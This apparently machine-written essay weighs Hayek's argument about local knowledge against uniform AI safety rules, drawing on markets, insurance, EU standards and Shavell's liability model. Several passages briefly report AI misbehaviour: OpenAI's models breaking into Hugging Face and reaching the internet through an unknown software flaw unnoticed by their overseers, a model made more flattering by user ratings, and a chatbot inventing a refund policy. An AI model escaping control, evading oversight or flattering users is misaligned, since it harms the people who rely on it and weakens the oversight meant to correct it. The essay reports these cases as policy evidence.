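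The premiums on these insurance policies are the most convincing example of a price that could reflect knowledge about a particular deployment. Somebody has to examine the system in use before a policy can be sold, and a company with a better system can expect better terms. Insurance works for failures that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay for, such as a chatbot that quotes the wrong refund policy. Premiums provide much less information about a fault that thousands of customers share or a danger that has never materialised. Insurance also relies on tests, inspections and written standards, the same tools a regulator would use, so its success would be evidence against the claim that outsiders can't obtain local knowledge.

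### Share prices

Investors lose money when a company they own causes an expensive accident, so they have a reason to find out how dangerous its products are. The best evidence that share prices can reflect such knowledge comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, studied the shares of the space shuttle's four main contractors on the day of the Challenger disaster. Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, Rockwell International built the shuttle and its main engines, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters. All four fell soon after the news. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in Thiokol because sellers so outnumbered buyers. Thiokol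 ended the day down almost 12 per cent, while the others fell about 2 or 3 per cent.

Nobody had publicly established the cause. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, showed on television that the rubber used in the boosters' seals lost its springiness in iced water. The commission's report in June confirmed that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. Thiokol's market value had fallen by about $200 million on the first day, which Maloney and Mulherin found to be in line with what the accident eventually cost the company. They found no sign that insiders had sold, and couldn't say how the information had got into the price.

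A random guess among the four candidates would have picked Thiokol one time in four, so this single case doesn't prove that markets are good at finding causes. Still, the speed and size of the difference are impressive and fit Hayek's account well. Many traders knew a little about boosters, fuel tanks and contracts, and a price combined their guesses within hours.

But the price moved only after the shuttle was lost. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol argued against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. What the engineers knew could have saved seven lives, but it had no visible effect on the share price. They couldn't lawfully have traded on it, and the investors who could trade didn't have it. The $200 million also reflected what investors expected the accident to cost Thiokol, not the full loss to the families. A share price reflects harm to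 strangers only to the extent that the company will pay for it, in damages, lost contracts or repairs.

Investors sometimes pay to uncover trouble beforehand. In 2020 the research firm Hindenburg bet against shares in the truck maker Nikola, then published evidence that the company had made a promotional video by letting a truck without a working engine roll down a hill. Hindenburg could profit because Nikola's shares traded publicly and the truth would cost its shareholders money. Investors have less to gain from exposing a developer whose model endangers outsiders, unless the developer's shareholders would have to pay for the harm.

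Economists usually isolate the effect of an incident with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the whole market, then subtract that from its actual movement around the event. This is impossible for the Hugging Face attack because neither OpenAI, the company responsible, nor Hugging Face was listed. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the attack to affect its starting share price when it did list, but many other things would affect that price too. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Investors had valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023, but the difference isn't a useful measure of what the attack cost, because AI grew for three years between the two valuations.

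When listed companies' shares do react sharply to AI, the reason is often competition. Tech Newsday's *JFrog shares drop after Anthropic launches Claude Code Security* (2026) reports that shares in the software company JFrog fell almost 25 per cent in a day in February 2026, when Anthropic launched a tool that finds and helps to fix security flaws. Investors feared that JFrog would lose customers. Five months later, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in JFrog's program Artifactory, but the February fall did not reflect that flaw. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 per cent on a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, but it suggested that Google might be falling behind its rivals.

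### Bets on catastrophe

A prediction market puts a price directly on an event. A contract might pay one dollar if an AI system causes more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident before 2030. If the contract trades at eight cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 8 per cent, leaving aside interest and their attitudes to risk. A security specialist who thinks the chance is 20 per cent can expect to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. The price could reflect many people's knowledge in this way without any of them having to persuade an official.

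Prediction markets don't work for the worst outcomes. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if AI kills nearly everyone. A buyer who is right won't be alive to collect the dollar, or will have nothing to spend it on. A seller who charges three cents keeps the money in every future in which money is still useful. People will sell such contracts for almost nothing even if they believe the danger is great, so a price near zero isn't evidence of safety.

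Someone who expects catastrophe can bet on it by taking money now and promising to repay more later if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Those terms amount to a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If Caplan could otherwise have earned 1 per cent above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $114 over the 13 years. He therefore does better with the bet, on average, if he thinks the world has more than a 57 per cent chance of surviving AI until then.

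Bets on smaller disasters can pay out, but they give limited help in preventing them. If a contract that pays a dollar after an incident trades at eight cents, the price implies about an 8 percent chance, but no one can tell from it which safeguard would lower the chance to 4 percent. Traders could bet separately on the chance of an incident if Congress passes a safety law and the chance if it doesn't, with bets cancelled if their condition isn't met. But Congress is more likely to pass a law when the danger looks serious, so the price could be higher in the bets that assume the law passes, even if the law made everyone safer.

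### What interest rates can show

The Caplan bet is a small version of a much larger market. Every loan is partly a bet that the future will arrive and that money will be useful when it does. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is approximately:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People save less if they think they may not live to enjoy their savings, or if they expect to be much richer, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate.

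In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to ask whether markets expected AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity soon. They found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the model predicts. Long-term rates were low at the time, so they concluded that bond markets didn't expect either outcome in the next few decades.

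*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect much faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely than before. Neither interpretation fits a growing fear of disaster. But the study covers a limited number of releases, and other news also moves bond yields over several weeks.

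Investors may have been right about AI, or they may not have thought about it much. Either way, interest rates are hard to use as a safety signal because faster growth and greater danger both raise them. If *ρ* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1, a rate of 5.5 per cent is consistent with growth of 4.5 per cent and no danger, or with growth of 1.5 per cent and a 3 per cent chance every year that everyone dies. When the price of tin rises, users should use less of it whatever the cause, but a government would want to welcome AI in the first case and stop it in the second.

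It is also hard to profit from correctly predicting extinction. An investor who expects it can borrow heavily and spend the money now, or bet that long-term bonds will fall in value. The bet on bonds pays only if other investors come to share the fear early enough for the investor to spend the gains. An expert who is certain of disaster but doubts that anyone else will see it coming has nothing to gain from that bet, so the expert's knowledge does not affect the price. Even if the fear spread and interest rates rose, all borrowers would pay more, including home buyers, and the developer creating the danger would pay no more than anyone else with the same credit.

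### Who pays to find out

All these prices depend on somebody acquiring knowledge, which is sometimes expensive. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that when it is, no market price can reveal everything that traders know.

Suppose it did. Anyone could learn the results of an expensive investigation simply by looking at the price, so nobody would pay to investigate. The price would then contain no results, and a trader who did investigate could make a large profit. That would bring investigators back, until the price again revealed everything and their reward disappeared. The market can't settle at either extreme. Grossman and Stiglitz found that it settles in between, where other influences on the price, such as people selling shares because they need cash, partly hide what the informed traders know. If *c* is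 the cost of investigating, *a* measures traders' dislike of risk, and *V* is the variance of the return (a measure of uncertainty), their condition is:

*c* = (1 / 2*a*) × ln(*V* for those who see only the price / *V* for those who investigate)

The price reveals less as the cost of investigating rises. If investigating costs nothing, the two variances are equal and the price reveals everything there is to know. If it costs $100 and *a* is 0.001 per dollar, people who see only the price must face about 22 per cent more variance than those who investigate.

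This doesn't refute Hayek, who never said that prices were perfect, and whose examples mostly involve knowledge that takes little effort to obtain. A mine owner learns of a flood by owning the mine, and a shipper learns of an empty hold by running ships. Some knowledge about AI is just as easy to obtain. A hospital knows without research whether it has a pharmacist at weekends. But somebody has to study whether its sepsis alarm works, as the Michigan team did.

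When an AI system endangers outsiders, a trader's reward for investigating can be far smaller than the benefit to society. Suppose it costs $2 million to test a publicly traded developer's model properly, and the test would reveal a flaw that will cause strangers $50 million of harm. If the developer will have to pay only a tenth of that, its shares are worth $5 million less than investors think. A trader who discovers the flaw might capture $500,000 of that before the price adjusts. The trader would therefore lose $1.5 million by paying for a test worth 25 times its cost to society.

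In the Hugging Face case, the evidence of what the agents had done was in OpenAI's logs, and no outside trader could buy access to them. OpenAI arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Outsiders would therefore learn what had happened only after the attack, through an agreement with the company that held the logs.

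## How fast capabilities change and how fast rules and markets learn

Hayek argued for local decisions because circumstances change, and he wanted the people who notice a change first to make the decisions. In his example of tin, the metal becomes scarcer but its properties stay the same. An AI system can itself change, and the firm that uses it may not be the first to notice.

### When the product itself changes

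A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot on a developer's model usually has no copy of the model. Its software sends each customer's question to the developer's computers, along with the name of the model that should answer. Some names refer to whichever version is newest, so the developer can replace the model behind thousands of chatbots, hospital tools and bank systems overnight without any deployer doing anything. Other names refer to a dated version, which stays the same until the developer withdraws it, and every deployer using one has to switch before then.

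In 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved over the same period and overtook GPT-4. Anyone who had learned in March that GPT-4 was the better model for such questions would have been wrong by June.

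An update can make some of a deployer's knowledge out of date. The pharmacy still knows that many of its customers are elderly and that it has no pharmacist on Sundays, but what it has learned about the chatbot's mistakes may no longer be true. Staff may have noticed that the chatbot underreacts to vague descriptions of pain and instructed it to ask a follow-up question. After the update, that instruction may be unnecessary, and the chatbot may have started missing signs of a stroke.

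Suppose 2,000 pharmacies use the same chatbot, and at each one it has 20 conversations a year with customers who are having a heart attack. An update raises the share of these heart attacks it misses from 5 to 15 per cent. At a single pharmacy, expected misses rise from one a year to three, an increase that could easily happen by chance. Across all 2,000, they rise from five or six a day to about 16. Anyone who could see all the conversations and recognise a missed heart attack would notice the increase within days.

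Hayek's reason for trusting the person on the spot therefore favours the developer in this case, because the developer knows when the model changed and can see the effects across many deployments. The pharmacy is better placed to notice effects that never appear in a conversation, such as a customer coming back in a worse state.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how a small defect in one large model can spread to every setting that relies on it. Large models are expensive to train and cheap to reuse, so many firms build on the same few. The resulting failures are connected, while the local shocks Hayek described were mostly separate. Still, a repair can spread just as quickly as the defect did.

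### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek's 1945 essay is about knowledge that people already have. In his 1968 lecture "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he argued that competition also produces knowledge that nobody had. He compared it to a sporting contest or an exam, which would be pointless if everyone knew beforehand who would do best. Nobody knows in advance which products people will want or how to make them most cheaply. Rival firms try different products and methods, and their profits and losses show which ones worked.

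This objection to safety standards differs from the one about dispersed knowledge because it would apply even if a regulator knew everything that anyone knew. Suppose medical chatbots are new and three firms handle possible heart attacks differently. One shows a fixed warning, one asks follow-up questions, and one passes the customer to a pharmacist. If a regulator makes the fixed warning compulsory in the first year, the other firms may drop their own methods. The warning may be the worst of the three, but after a few years there would be little evidence of that. The pseudonymous engineer prof serious, who recommends observing harms before writing rules, also worries about restrictions that are justified by uncertainty and then preserve it. Engineers may also build a rule's assumptions so deeply into their systems that repealing the rule does not undo its effects.

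Hayek admitted that nobody can test his claim in the cases where it matters most. If people don't know which facts competition would reveal, they can't check how many it has revealed. A more practical difficulty is that competitors find whatever brings them a reward. In April 2025, ChatGPT users gave higher ratings to flattering answers, and the update made the model more flattering. Competition will lead firms to safer methods only if they lose something by using unsafe ones.

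If a standard requires every medical chatbot to recognise 95 per cent of the emergencies in a test, firms have a reason to look for the cheapest way to do so, and the regulator doesn't have to know which method will be cheapest. Hayek's 1968 argument is therefore strong against design standards but much weaker against performance standards, although these can also keep a poor test in use.

### How fast AI is changing

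The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Among models without this feature, the best score has risen by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored about 147 seven months later.

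Prices have fallen quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold a year on a harder set. Investment is not slowing either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

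Falling costs affect whom a rule can reach. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Suppose a regulator starts writing a rule for five large laboratories when a dangerous ability first appears, and the rule takes three years. If that lag holds, the ability will have been available on home computers for about two years by the time the rule takes effect.

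A rising index doesn't show which new abilities will appear, and experts have often guessed wrong. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of them, and then o3 solved more than 25 per cent. A regulator that had relied on Tao's forecast would have been unprepared, and so would a hospital or an insurer.

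### Why rules are slow to change

Dickinson argues that American agencies struggle to keep rules up to date because of *ossification*, the build-up of procedures that makes rulemaking slow and rigid. An agency must analyse a proposed rule's costs and benefits, sometimes assess its environmental effects, get it through review elsewhere in the executive branch, and answer public comments. Because the agency also expects to be sued, its lawyers join the drafting team and can veto parts they think a court would reject. Agencies are then reluctant to repeat this process, and may turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but less open to the public.

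These delays don't depend on what officials know, since an agency could understand exactly how a new chatbot fails and still need years to change a rule about it. Dickinson thinks the delay is especially damaging for AI because it leaves lawmakers to choose between acting without enough facts and doing nothing. Scholars call this the *pacing problem*. But the informal revisions that Lee mentions show that ossification isn't universal.

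Delay can also keep a restriction in place, as it has in aviation. Federal rules require drone operators to keep their aircraft in sight unless they get a waiver. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) points out that the government proposed easing this limit in 2025, but the change had not taken effect by October 2026. A company such as Amazon can afford to keep seeking approvals in the meantime, but a start-up may not.

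### Europe's late standards

The European Union offers the clearest test so far of how quickly a central authority can write detailed AI standards. Its AI Act leaves much of the detail about high-risk duties to harmonised standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the Commission set a new one, which *AI Act* gives as August 2025 and slides from the Council of the EU give as August 2026. Most of the standards have missed both dates.

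In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut for publishing standards. Normally they invite comments on a draft, revise it, and then hold a formal vote. Under the shortcut, they can publish without the vote if the response to the draft is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time by delaying the use of what the commenters know. If a hospital reports that a proposed test doesn't suit its wards, the standards bodies won't address the problem until the next version.

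CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and checks its own work. The Parliament's researchers date its publication as a harmonised standard to October and report that the others were still in development then. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models and relied on a code of practice instead.

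By then lawmakers had postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to explain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) notes that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

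At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the best models would gain about 19 points during the 16-month postponement for listed uses, nearly twice the difference between o1-mini and o3. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, the EU has learned that its timetable was wrong but has learned much less about whether its requirements were wrong.

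The same regulation is also evidence that the EU can respond to a new harm. After lawmakers wrote the AI Act, apps that make realistic nude pictures of real people became widespread. The regulation bans AI systems intended to produce such pictures without consent or to produce sexual images of children. It also bans other systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, 28 months after the AI Act came into force. It needed no technical standard, and its requirements can change without a new law because companies must keep up with the state of the art in safeguards.

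### Learning times compared

Slow lawmaking supports Hayek's side only if the alternatives are faster. Their records vary widely.

| Who had to respond | Start | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to a flattering chatbot | Release begins, April 2025 | It restores the previous version | 5 days |
| A Canadian tribunal, to a chatbot's false advice | Air Canada's chatbot misleads a passenger, November 2022 | The tribunal awards damages, February 2024 | 15 months |
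| EU lawmakers, to AI-made sexual images | AI Act comes into force, August 2024 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 28 months |
| European standards bodies, to the Commission's request | Request, May 2023 | First standard, July 2026 | 38 months |
| American hospitals, to a poor sepsis alarm | Michigan study, 2021 | More than 100 organisations still use it, August 2025 | Over 4 years, unfinished |
| A Florida jury, to a fatal crash with Tesla's driver assistance on | Crash, April 2019 | Verdict, August 2025 | 6 years |
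| The US Supreme Court, to a computer-fraud law | Law enacted, 1986 | First ruling, 2021 | 35 years |

The tasks differ in size, because OpenAI had to fix only its own product, while the EU ban binds every provider. Even so, courts took two of the three longest times, and Dickinson and Chisholm would rely on courts most.

Chisholm uses the Air Canada case to show that ordinary negligence law already covers AI. The airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But the sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, the facts were simple, and the passenger had kept a screenshot. The Tesla case is probably a better guide to serious harm. The jury held the company partly responsible for a death and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla updated its software many times in the six years between the crash and the verdict,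 so the jury was judging a system that had since changed. The threat of such a verdict can influence a company much earlier, but only roughly, because nobody knows how the jury will decide.

Dickinson presents the computer-fraud law as a warning against legislating for new technology. Congress wrote it in 1986 against hackers who broke into government and financial systems, and later extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. It also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which could include an employee who checked personal email at work. Appeals courts disagreed about that phrase for decades, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that misusing information one is entitled to see doesn't break this law. The case involved a police officer who had looked up a number plate for private reasons. This history does show that a law can cover conduct its writers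 never had in mind. But the disputed phrase was broad, and Congress had left judges to settle its meaning case by case, which is close to the method Dickinson recommends.

Insurers learn from claims, and they may never receive enough claims about any one version of a model to estimate how often it fails. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacy chains and receives about 20 claims a year. With *N* claims, its estimate of the yearly rate has a margin of error of roughly 2/√*N*. It needs 100 claims, or five years of data, to reduce the margin to 20 per cent. If the developer replaces the model every six months, only about ten claims will concern any one version, and the margin will be about 63 per cent. The insurer can combine claims from several versions, but only by assuming that those versions fail equally often. It does have one advantage over a legislature, which is that policies usually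 last a year, so it can change its terms at each renewal without repealing a law.

OpenAI's five-day response is the only one in the table that keeps up with the technology, and it was made in favourable circumstances. Users could see the flattery, OpenAI wanted to keep those users, and the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff saw no signs of the attack until after Hugging Face had announced it. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't restore the previous version on other people's machines.

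### No rules, broad rules or rules that change

Dickinson concludes from the pacing problem that innovation should go ahead by default, with legal restrictions following once someone has shown harm. Kolt and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, arguing that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time because a defect in a widely used system can spread until action no longer helps. They compare early intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when officials know least. A regulator that needs three years to act therefore has a reason to start sooner, unless it can find a way to act faster.

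Dickinson's reason for preferring broad laws comes from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. A precise rule is hard to write because lawmakers must work out its content in advance. A broad requirement such as "drive at a reasonable speed" is easier to write but harder to apply, because drivers, police and judges must work out what it means each time. When facts change quickly, it makes sense to leave more of the content until later. But people also need to know what the law requires. Montana relied on a broad requirement of this kind for daytime driving from late 1995 until 1998, when its supreme court struck it down as too vague to tell drivers what was illegal. Broad wording can also become outdated. Dickinson notes that Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 technology-neutral, but home video recorders and digital streaming still led to unforeseen disputes.

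Lawmakers can instead write rules that expire or that officials can update. Kolt and colleagues compared four major frameworks and found that each includes some way to change it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is hard to amend, but the Commission can change certain parts through secondary legislation. None of the four specifies what information should lead to a change, however, so it isn't clear what the EU would need to learn before adding a use to its high-risk list or removing one. Rules that are easy to update are also easy to abolish. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

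An update to the model could trigger a review. A regulator could require developers to warn deployers before changing a model, and require hospitals to repeat their safety tests before relying on the new version. Neither duty becomes outdated when models improve, and the regulator doesn't have to predict how they will change. But the rule should let developers return to an earlier version at once. If OpenAI had needed to give 60 days' notice before withdrawing its flattering update, users would have been left with it for two more months.

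### Dynamism and stasis

Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* distinguishes rules that allow for change from rules that resist it. Toner explains that Postrel calls a world of constant creation, discovery and competition *dynamism*, and a regulated world that values stability and control *stasis*. Stasist rules settle the details of each new situation and apply them to everyone, on the assumption that technologies and tastes will stay the same. The contrast cuts across party lines. On trade, for example, Postrel's stasists included people on the right worried about sovereignty and people on the left worried about social justice.

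Toner finds stasist tendencies in parts of the AI safety community, including the common assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects and a 2023 push to license the training of advanced models. Her most extreme example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that if some future invention could destroy civilisation, being able to deal with any such invention would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Toner replies that many dangers depend on how society responds to an invention, and that treating them all as inevitable disasters would be a mistake.

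Postrel's dynamist rules let people act on their own knowledge, which is Hayek's point. They also apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, allow commitments that others can enforce, protect criticism and competition, and provide a general framework within which people can build more specific rules. Toner thinks transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and outside audits fit this description well. She also values open models, though she would accept some precautionary delay before developers release the most advanced ones. On this view, California's SB 53 is fairly dynamist because developers write their own commitments, while a law that prescribed one testing method for everyone would be stasist.

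Toner doesn't think rejecting stasist policies deals with the danger. AI systems that escape control, people who misuse AI, or a gradual loss of human influence could each end the open future that Postrel wants. An economy in which AI systems invented and traded while people had no say wouldn't count as dynamic, however fast it changed. Handling these dangers by concentrating power would fail too. Toner admits to having no full solution, and Postrel's contrast between dynamism and stasis doesn't supply one. The contrast can help in choosing between two rules that would both prevent a disaster, but not in determining whether a rule would prevent one.

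### Watching closely and acting quickly

In practice, prof serious proposes an observatory with enough technical staff to see how people use AI and detect harm early. It would have access to relevant data, receive reports of accidents and near misses, and hear from the people affected. It would also need to report directly to bodies that could order a change to a system or restrict a particular use. Permanent regulation would develop from what the observatory learned. In the pharmacy example, the observatory could notice the rise in missed heart attacks within days and have the developer restore the old model, when each pharmacy had seen only one or two cases.

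The proposal responds to Hayek's concern with change, but relies on a central body to notice the change. It also avoids locking firms into one method, because an order to fix a particular fault lets them choose how to fix it. How quickly the observatory could act would depend on legal details that prof serious doesn't settle. If every order had to go through the procedures that Dickinson describes, the observatory would take years to act on a problem it had noticed within days. If its orders took effect immediately, a mistaken one could disable thousands of useful products at once, so firms would need a quick way to appeal.

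Both prof serious and Kolt and colleagues want regulators who can respond quickly, but they disagree about how much evidence regulators need before acting. prof serious would allow action before anyone is hurt if tests or near misses point to a danger, but not on conjecture about what AI might become able to do. Kolt and colleagues would sometimes act on less. A flaw in a widely used tool for automated share trading could do most of its damage in an afternoon, and they give such a flaw as an example of when a regulator may have to step in before the losses have fully appeared.

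## When a uniform rule does better than better-informed local choice

Even if every deployer knows its own risks better than any regulator could, a uniform rule can do better than leaving the choice to deployers, because they may not have enough incentive to prevent the dangers they know about. Economists have worked out when weak incentives cause more harm than a regulator's ignorance.

### Shavell's four factors

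The standard comparison of liability and regulation as ways to control accidents is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. A law journal published it in 1984. Liability lets people choose their own precautions but makes them pay for the harm they cause, while regulation requires them to take precautions that an authority chose in advance. Shavell argues that which works better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether they can escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

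The knowledge factor corresponds to Hayek's argument. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of a tree in a back garden that might fall on the neighbour's garage. The owner knows far more about the tree than any official does, which favours liability. But officials can easily learn how to pasteurise milk safely, and they may understand some health and environmental risks better than the firms that create them.

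Ability to pay matters because a firm can't lose more than it has. If a hotel fire would cause $50 million of harm and the owner has $5 million, the threat of paying damages gives the owner little reason to worry about the other $45 million. Lawyers call such an owner "judgment proof", a problem that Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Injurers may also escape suit because victims can't trace the harm to its source, or because the harm is spread so thinly that no one finds it worth suing. Limited ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both favour regulation.

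Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because a court has to act only when someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to check firms that may never hurt anybody.

Hayek's argument concerns only the first of these factors, so it counts against a safety standard only if deployers would pay for enough of the harm they cause.

### The bookshop and the clinic

An invented example shows how much is enough. A bookshop and a clinic each use a chatbot. An accident would cause a loss of 4 at the bookshop, perhaps by charging customers twice, and a loss of 64 at the clinic. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. A deployer that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + *x*), so an accident is certain if it spends nothing, and spending 3 reduces the chance to a quarter. If the loss is *L*, the cost of care and accidents together is:

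*x* + *L*/(1 + *x*)

Spending more on care lowers the expected loss at a rate of *L*/(1 + *x*)² per unit spent. More spending is worthwhile until that rate falls to 1, at *x* = √*L* − 1.

If deployers must pay for all the harm they cause, each will choose this amount for itself. The bookshop spends √4 − 1 = 1, which leaves a one-half chance of harm and an expected loss of 2, for a total of 3. The clinic spends √64 − 1 = 7, which leaves a one-eighth chance of harm and an expected loss of 8, for a total of 15. The combined total is 18, the lowest possible.

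If a regulator sets one rule for both but knows only that the average loss is 34, its best rule requires each to spend √34 − 1, or about 4.83. The bookshop's total rises to 5.5 because it spends nearly five times as much as it should, and the clinic's rises to 15.8 because it spends too little. Their combined total is about 21.3, compared with 18 before. The difference of 3.3 is the value of the deployers' knowledge, and the regulator could recover it if deployers' reports allowed it to distinguish the clinic from the bookshop.

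Finally, suppose the deployers decide for themselves, but neither can pay more than 16. The bookshop can still cover its whole loss, so it behaves as before and its total is still 3. The clinic acts as though an accident would cost only 16, so it spends √16 − 1 = 3, which leaves a one-in-four chance of an accident. The harm is still 64, so the expected loss is 16 and the clinic's total is 19. Their combined total is 22, which is higher than under the regulator's rule.

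In this last case, the clinic is still Hayek's "man on the spot" and knows as much as it did under full liability. It knows more than the regulator, but the regulator's rule produces a better result.

Small changes to the example would remove the rule's advantage, though. If the deployers could pay slightly more than 18, liability would do better than the rule, even though the clinic would pay for less than a third of the harm. The rule's lead of 0.7 would also disappear if checking compliance cost more than about 0.34 per deployer and lawsuits cost nothing. Local knowledge is valuable here because the two losses differ so much. If they were 25 and 36, full liability would cost 20 and the best uniform rule about 20.1, so slightly weakening liability could make it do worse than the rule.

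### Using a rule and liability together

Shavell recommends using both methods in most cases. Suppose the bookshop and the clinic can pay in full, but only half of all accidents lead to a lawsuit. Each then acts as though its loss were half as large. The bookshop spends 0.41 and the clinic 4.66, and the total is 19.2. If a regulator also requires each to spend at least 1, the bookshop raises its spending to the right level, while the clinic already spends more than that. The total falls to 19.0.

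| Arrangement | Bookshop's care | Clinic's care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Half of accidents lead to suits, with a minimum of 1 | 1 | 4.66 | 19.0 |
| Half of accidents lead to suits | 0.41 | 4.66 | 19.2 |
| Uniform rule based on the average loss | 4.83 | 4.83 | 21.3 |
| Liability, but neither can pay more than 16 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

The minimum is lower than the rule the regulator would set on its own, because liability already makes the clinic spend more. In Shavell's numerical example, parties would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone would require each to spend about $86 on care. If the parties have $80,000 each and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the best minimum falls to $70, which affects only those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If they have $60,000 each and a 50 per cent chance of being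 sued, liability is too weak to help, and the best minimum is $86 again.

A low minimum combined with liability therefore wastes little local knowledge, but only if a firm that meets the minimum can still be held liable. A law that protected every compliant firm from lawsuits would remove the clinic's reason to do more than the bookshop does.

Regulators may also know things that deployers don't. Shavell extends the model to harm with two parts, one that depends on the party's own circumstances and one that only the regulator knows. This resembles the division between deployment-specific knowledge and capability knowledge. Suppose a flaw in the underlying AI model adds 32 to the loss from any accident, so that the true losses are 36 and 96, but the bookshop and clinic still believe they are 4 and 64. Even under full liability, they spend 1 and 7 on precautions, and the total cost, including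 expected accident losses, is 38. A uniform rule based on the true average loss, 66, reduces the total to 30.5.

If the regulator could tell deployers about the flaw, liability would do slightly better than the rule, at 29.6. Shavell assumes that technical information is sometimes too hard to communicate, and the continued use of Epic's first sepsis model suggests this can happen.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

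American states have begun to bring liability suits against AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman. In announcing the suit, Florida's Attorney General alleged that OpenAI and Altman marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

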